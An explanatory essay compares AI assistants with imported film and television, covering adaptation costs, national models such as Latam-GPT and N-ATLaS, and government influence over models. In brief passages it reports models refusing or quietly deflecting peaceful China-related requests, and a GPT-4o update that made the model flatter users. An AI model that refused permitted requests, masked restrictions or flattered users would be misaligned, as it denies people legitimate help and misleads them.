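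Presenting several views suits questions where users want to make up their own minds, such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy. It is less suitable for a message about a death, where a survey of possible consolations might seem cold. It also makes replies longer, and Hitzig and colleagues note that satisfying all the criteria in their full dataset could make an answer far too long. The model still decides which views are worth including. Some tasks also allow only one result. For example, an assistant can describe three ways to refuse a boss's request, but if the user asks it to send the email, it has to pick one.

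## How AI training differs from film and news

Four conditions limited the influence of imported music and television: some local work was cheap to make, and audiences could usually tell what was foreign, had many titles to choose from, and interpreted what they saw by their own standards. All four are weaker for AI assistants. However, changing how a finished model answers costs a company, a government or a single user far less than remaking a film would.

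### Adapting an expensive product cheaply

Training a model in general abilities, such as following an argument or writing code, has a large fixed cost. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts it at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars for a leading model. This makes a leading model more like a Hollywood film than a pop song, and, as in film, companies with large home markets can afford the most expensive product. The study estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a weaker but usable model for $8 to 14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $19 to 32 million on older A100s.

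Adapting an existing model costs much less. A Chilean broadcaster that buys an American serial can dub it but can't reshoot it. The Chilean-led team behind Latam-GPT, launched in February 2026, could download Meta's Llama 3.1 for free and continue training it on text from the region. The computing this takes is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Adapting the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta had already trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took 50 times as much computing. In the talk *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), who leads the project's pre-training team, puts the cost of the adaptation at $360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on only 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million, and a model with 671 billion parameters would cost $13 million.

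These prices cover the computing for a single training run, not salaries, failed attempts or the years spent asking libraries for documents. Adaptation can also damage a model. Florez shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falling from 73% to 63% as the model learned the new material. The team tried to limit the decline by using smaller training steps and mixing science and mathematics back into the data.

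Adaptation is worthwhile when the revenue or public value it adds exceeds its cost. Suppose a regional version adds 10 cents of value per user over a year, after which a better base model replaces it. If the version costs $360,000, it needs 3.6 million users to break even. A model trained from scratch for $8 million would need 80 million, even if it were equally good. A customer in Lima who would pay for ChatGPT anyway brings in no extra revenue when its answers become more Peruvian, so a company may skip an adaptation that its users would like. A government can also count benefits that nobody pays for, such as a clinic's chatbot understanding more of its patients.

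Cheap adaptation helps exporters as well as local producers. In the earlier television example, cultural discount reduced an import's value to 7 for an audience that valued a local drama at 10. If the exporter can raise that value to 9 by adapting the import slightly, viewers get a show closer to their taste, but the local producer's advantage falls from 3 to 1. In *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, Rivero (2026) expects a similar effect in AI, because large companies can tune their models on Spanish and Portuguese at minimal cost. Latin Americans could then get more representative answers from a more concentrated group of suppliers.

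### Answers with no country of origin

Viewers of *Dallas* knew they were watching Texans, but someone reading an AI model's reply in fluent Arabic sees no comparable sign of where its stance comes from. English web text, an American company's guidelines, raters in several countries and another model's example answers may all have shaped that stance, so even the developer might be unable to name its country of origin.

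Quotas like those for French radio can't be applied to AI assistants, because the radio quotas depend on each song having an artist with a nationality. A regulator can't sensibly require 40% of an assistant's answers to be French.

AI users also have less variety to choose from than film and television audiences. A Brazilian viewer could watch a novela at eight and an American film at ten, but someone who relies on one assistant gets recipes, help with a contract and advice about a divorce from the same model. Switching to another assistant is easy but may not change much, since the 21 models in the Meta study gave similar kinds of answers. Because one model serves many countries, a mistake such as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users can affect all of them at once, and a correction can reach them just as quickly.

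Users can reinterpret an assistant's advice, much as one Arab group gave the *Dallas* episode a different ending. But people often ask an assistant for text to use rather than a story to discuss. Participants in the email experiment kept about nine tenths of the draft, which leaves little room for reinterpretation.

That group had to imagine its ending, but a chatbot would write it in seconds. This ability to answer differently on request probably reduces the effects of concentration more than anything else, although it helps only people who know what to ask for, and one-sided training can weaken it.

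### Feedback and borrowed text

Film studios learned about foreign audiences mainly from ticket sales. An AI company can collect a rating on any answer and use it to train the next model. If it keeps track of which users prefer what, it can learn what people in Jakarta want much faster than a television exporter could. But a model trained on a single score that pools everyone's ratings will tend to reflect the preferences of the largest group of users.

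In either case, the company with the most users learns the most from feedback. The developer of a national model with few users collects few ratings, so it struggles to improve the model at what it was supposed to do better. This advantage for large developers increases concentration, even when the feedback improves their models' answers for people abroad.

Text written by models also ends up in other models' training data. According to Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the documentation for Nigeria's national model, its developers used Google Translate and OpenAI's models to translate example answers into Nigerian languages, and manually checked samples. A Yoruba speaker may therefore get advice that reflects the outlook of an English original. Television producers also borrowed from abroad, but the writers of Brazil's novelas invented their own heroines. Machine translation is valuable because it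 gives Nigerians answers in more languages, but it doesn't necessarily give them a wider choice of outlooks.

### National models so far

Governments and companies in many countries have responded by adapting foreign models. The table describes four of these projects.

| Model | Base model | Data added | Funding | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT (15 countries, led by Chile) | Meta's Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | About 300 billion tokens | About $550,000 | 891 downloads shown in July 2026 |
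| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), 9-billion version | Google's Gemma 2 | Regional text, then about 771,000 example answers | Two Indonesian companies | Indosat has not pursued user numbers |
| N-ATLaS (Nigeria) | Meta's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 392 million tokens | Federal government initiative | 259 downloads in a month, August 2026 |
| SEA-LION v4 (Singapore), Qwen version | Alibaba's Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | Part of a S$70 million programme | Local businesses and non-profits build on it |

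Latam-GPT's budget came from CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, and CAF, a regional development bank. AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) reports that the data include material from private sources and synthetic text for underrepresented subjects. The model works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous languages planned for later. Univision's *Latam-GPT* explains that the model is a base for building applications, not a public chatbot. The Chilean company Digevo plans to use it for customer-service bots that understand local slang.

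LatamGPT has 891 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is few for a region of more than 600 million people, though download counts are a poor measure of such a model's reach, since one download could serve a whole ministry. The licence for N-ATLaS allows only 1,000 active users per organisation without a separate agreement, and TechCabal reports that the model launched without an app for the public. Human evaluators gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 in English but only 2.7 in Yoruba.

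The telecom company Indosat, which has 94 million mobile customers, owns Sahabat-AI and developed it with the technology company GoTo. Adapting Google's model clearly improved it. GoTo's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* lists the adapted model's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages as 64.4 in Javanese, compared with 56.5 for the original. In Indonesian, where the original was already strong, the score rose only from 63.4 to 64.2. The last stage of training took about six hours on eight H100 chips.

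Finding a business case for the model has been harder. Sinha told Gordon, in *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages* (2026), that his own team didn't know how to make one, though he was confident that one would emerge. Meanwhile, Indosat has begun to include Google's Gemini in its mobile data plans. TelecomTV's *Indosat sees ARPU lift from AI services* (2026) quotes executives who expect services like Gemini to raise revenue per customer. A telecom company can evidently sell a foreign assistant more easily than its own, even in a populous country with its own languages.

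These projects have added much more local text than local preference data. Latam-GPT's plan includes DPO, but the version on Hugging Face in mid-2026 was labelled an SFT model. N-ATLaS also stopped at SFT, with human feedback listed as future work. Sahabat-AI had a short alignment stage after SFT, but its documentation doesn't describe a representative panel of Indonesian raters. The models may contain more information about local law, food and slang without having been trained on which answers local people prefer.

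### A second supplier

Developers who want a free base model now have alternatives to American ones, and China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have become the most popular choice. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that, among new models adapted from others, the share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share built on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

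This gives developers more bargaining power than they would have with one supplier, but the market is still narrow. The effective number of regions supplying base models would be about 1.8 if the remaining 26% were all American, and only about 2 if many small countries shared it. A national label can also hide a model's foreign origin, even from the taxpayers who helped pay for it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which had state funding and was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, was found from its configuration files to be DeepSeek V3.

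A second supplier also doesn't guarantee different values. In Haslett and colleagues' comparison, Chinese models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. They differ more clearly from American models on Chinese politics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were about China or about a foreign or fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China, especially if it involved mobilising people, even for a peaceful pro-government event.

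### How independent is an adapted model?

Adapted models have some practical independence because once a developer has downloaded the weights (the model's parameters), the original company can't switch them off as it could an online service. This protects Singapore if Alibaba stops offering Qwen, but developers still need computers. Latam-GPT's developers trained the first version in Amazon's cloud and run it in Microsoft's. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft will contribute $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, equal to nearly half the project's original budget.

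Adapted models are less independent in how they handle language and values. *Inherited Weights* (2026) points out that most models announced as national were pretrained elsewhere and adapted with relatively little local data. They often inherit the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units, called tokens, that companies charge for. A tokenizer designed mainly for English can therefore make the same message more expensive in another language. *Inherited Weights* found that, for most Latin-script languages of the Global South, a vocabulary built from Portuguese was cheaper than every global tokenizer it tested.

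The additional text amounted to 2% of the base model's original training text for Latam-GPT, 0.3% for SEA-LION and 0.003% for N-ATLaS. These percentages exaggerate how much the new models depend on their base models, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's stance on the subjects it covers, though probably not on others. A developer can also test for a known problem, such as refusals to answer questions about China, and try to train it away. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship-like behaviour, so developers have reason to run such tests. A slight tendency to favour individual choice in family disputes is harder to remove, because developers may not think to look for it.

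*Thomson* (2026), a report on another adapted model, argues that each generation can start from the previous one, so the original dependence eventually matters little in practice. This could happen, but Singapore has instead started new versions of its model from newer foreign ones. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) describes the change for version 4. Version 4.5 then started from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. While foreign base models keep improving quickly, a small developer gains more by switching to a new one than by building on its own previous model.

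Singapore has instead reduced its reliance on any single supplier. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions of SEA-LION built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) likewise describes Hebrew models built on three bases, from Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba.

Training from scratch gives a country much more control over the text and the tokenizer. Switzerland took this approach with Apertus, and Spain with *ALIA-40b*, which was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens of code and text in 35 European languages. But a model trained from scratch on the usual web text, and then on another model's example answers, could still have the same cultural defaults as existing models.

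Local development does not guarantee better answers. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compared models in six linguistic and cultural settings and found that some local models were significantly less accurate than foreign ones. However, HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2* reports that a Basque version of Llama easily beat the original in Basque and came third in a public contest, just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

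### Country versions and state control

Large developers have begun to offer governments local versions of their own models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. The company says that localisation in consumer products such as ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why.

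On the day OpenAI published this policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to fine-tune the model because retraining it would cost too much. The rule about balanced facts may not apply to this version, since OpenAI makes that commitment for products it offers directly to consumers, but its ban on using models for manipulation or mass surveillance applies to every version.

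The press-freedom objection to the New World Information and Communication Order takes a new form with AI, because a government that can set a model's defaults influences answers to private questions that no newspaper would have printed. People may also fail to notice this influence. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that models prompted in Chinese shifted from refusing requests towards deflecting them, and a polite change of subject may not alert the user to a restriction the way a refusal does.

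Albergotti thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run open models on their own phones. This is an advantage over broadcasting, but a smaller one if the restrictions are already in a model's weights. The old distinction between subsidies and censorship therefore still seems right. Paying for Quechua text or a Nigerian model doesn't stop anyone from using another assistant, but a rule that every assistant must reflect national values would give officials power over what assistants may say.

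### Data colonialism and cultural policy

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now appropriate data about people's lives much as colonial powers appropriated land and resources. Applied to AI, the criticism is that people in poorer countries supply text, clicks and badly paid data work, which a few foreign companies turn into models that the same people then pay to use. But copying a Hausa story doesn't use it up the way mining uses up copper, and leaving Hausa out of the data would make models worse for Hausa speakers. The criticism is therefore stronger as an argument about pay, consent and ownership than as one against collecting the data.

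Advocates of national models want countries to own more of the result. Rivero recounts that Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, told Wired that Latin Americans can't wait for foreign companies to ask what they need. Soto also wants the region's researchers to have a model they can study closely. That is easier to achieve than competing with ChatGPT, and engineers can learn from even a little-used model. But the project's team plans to publish the training data, some of which had never been online, and foreign companies could then train on it too. That might be the quickest way to make the world's most popular assistants more representative, but it would not reduce concentration.

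Others expect cheap adaptation to widen the supply of models without much help. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that free weights have made capable models available to many governments and companies. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) provides some evidence that these models already contain the knowledge they need. It tested about 80 models and found that nearly all had better access to local cultural knowledge in the local language, although their stronger English often hid this. Adaptation could bring out such knowledge cheaply. However, the low use of Latam-GPT and N-ATLaS suggests that making a local model is now easier than getting people to use it.

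International policy has so far produced more offers of technology than rules about culture. UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encouraged governments to examine how language technology affects human expression and endangered languages. UNESCO made AI a theme of its conference of culture ministers in Barcelona in September 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that China promised to provide AI as an "international public good". But Homeland Security News Wire warns that an institution able to spread AI models could also ration them, and notes that Chinese officials have begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

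The United States promotes American companies' AI systems through an export programme. In November 2026 that programme supported a partnership between OpenAI and Chile to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups. Chile had launched Latam-GPT nine months earlier, the month before its president left office. A Chilean ministry might sensibly use both systems. But OpenAI will have a chance to learn what Chilean officials need from an assistant, and that knowledge was supposed to be Latam-GPT's advantage.
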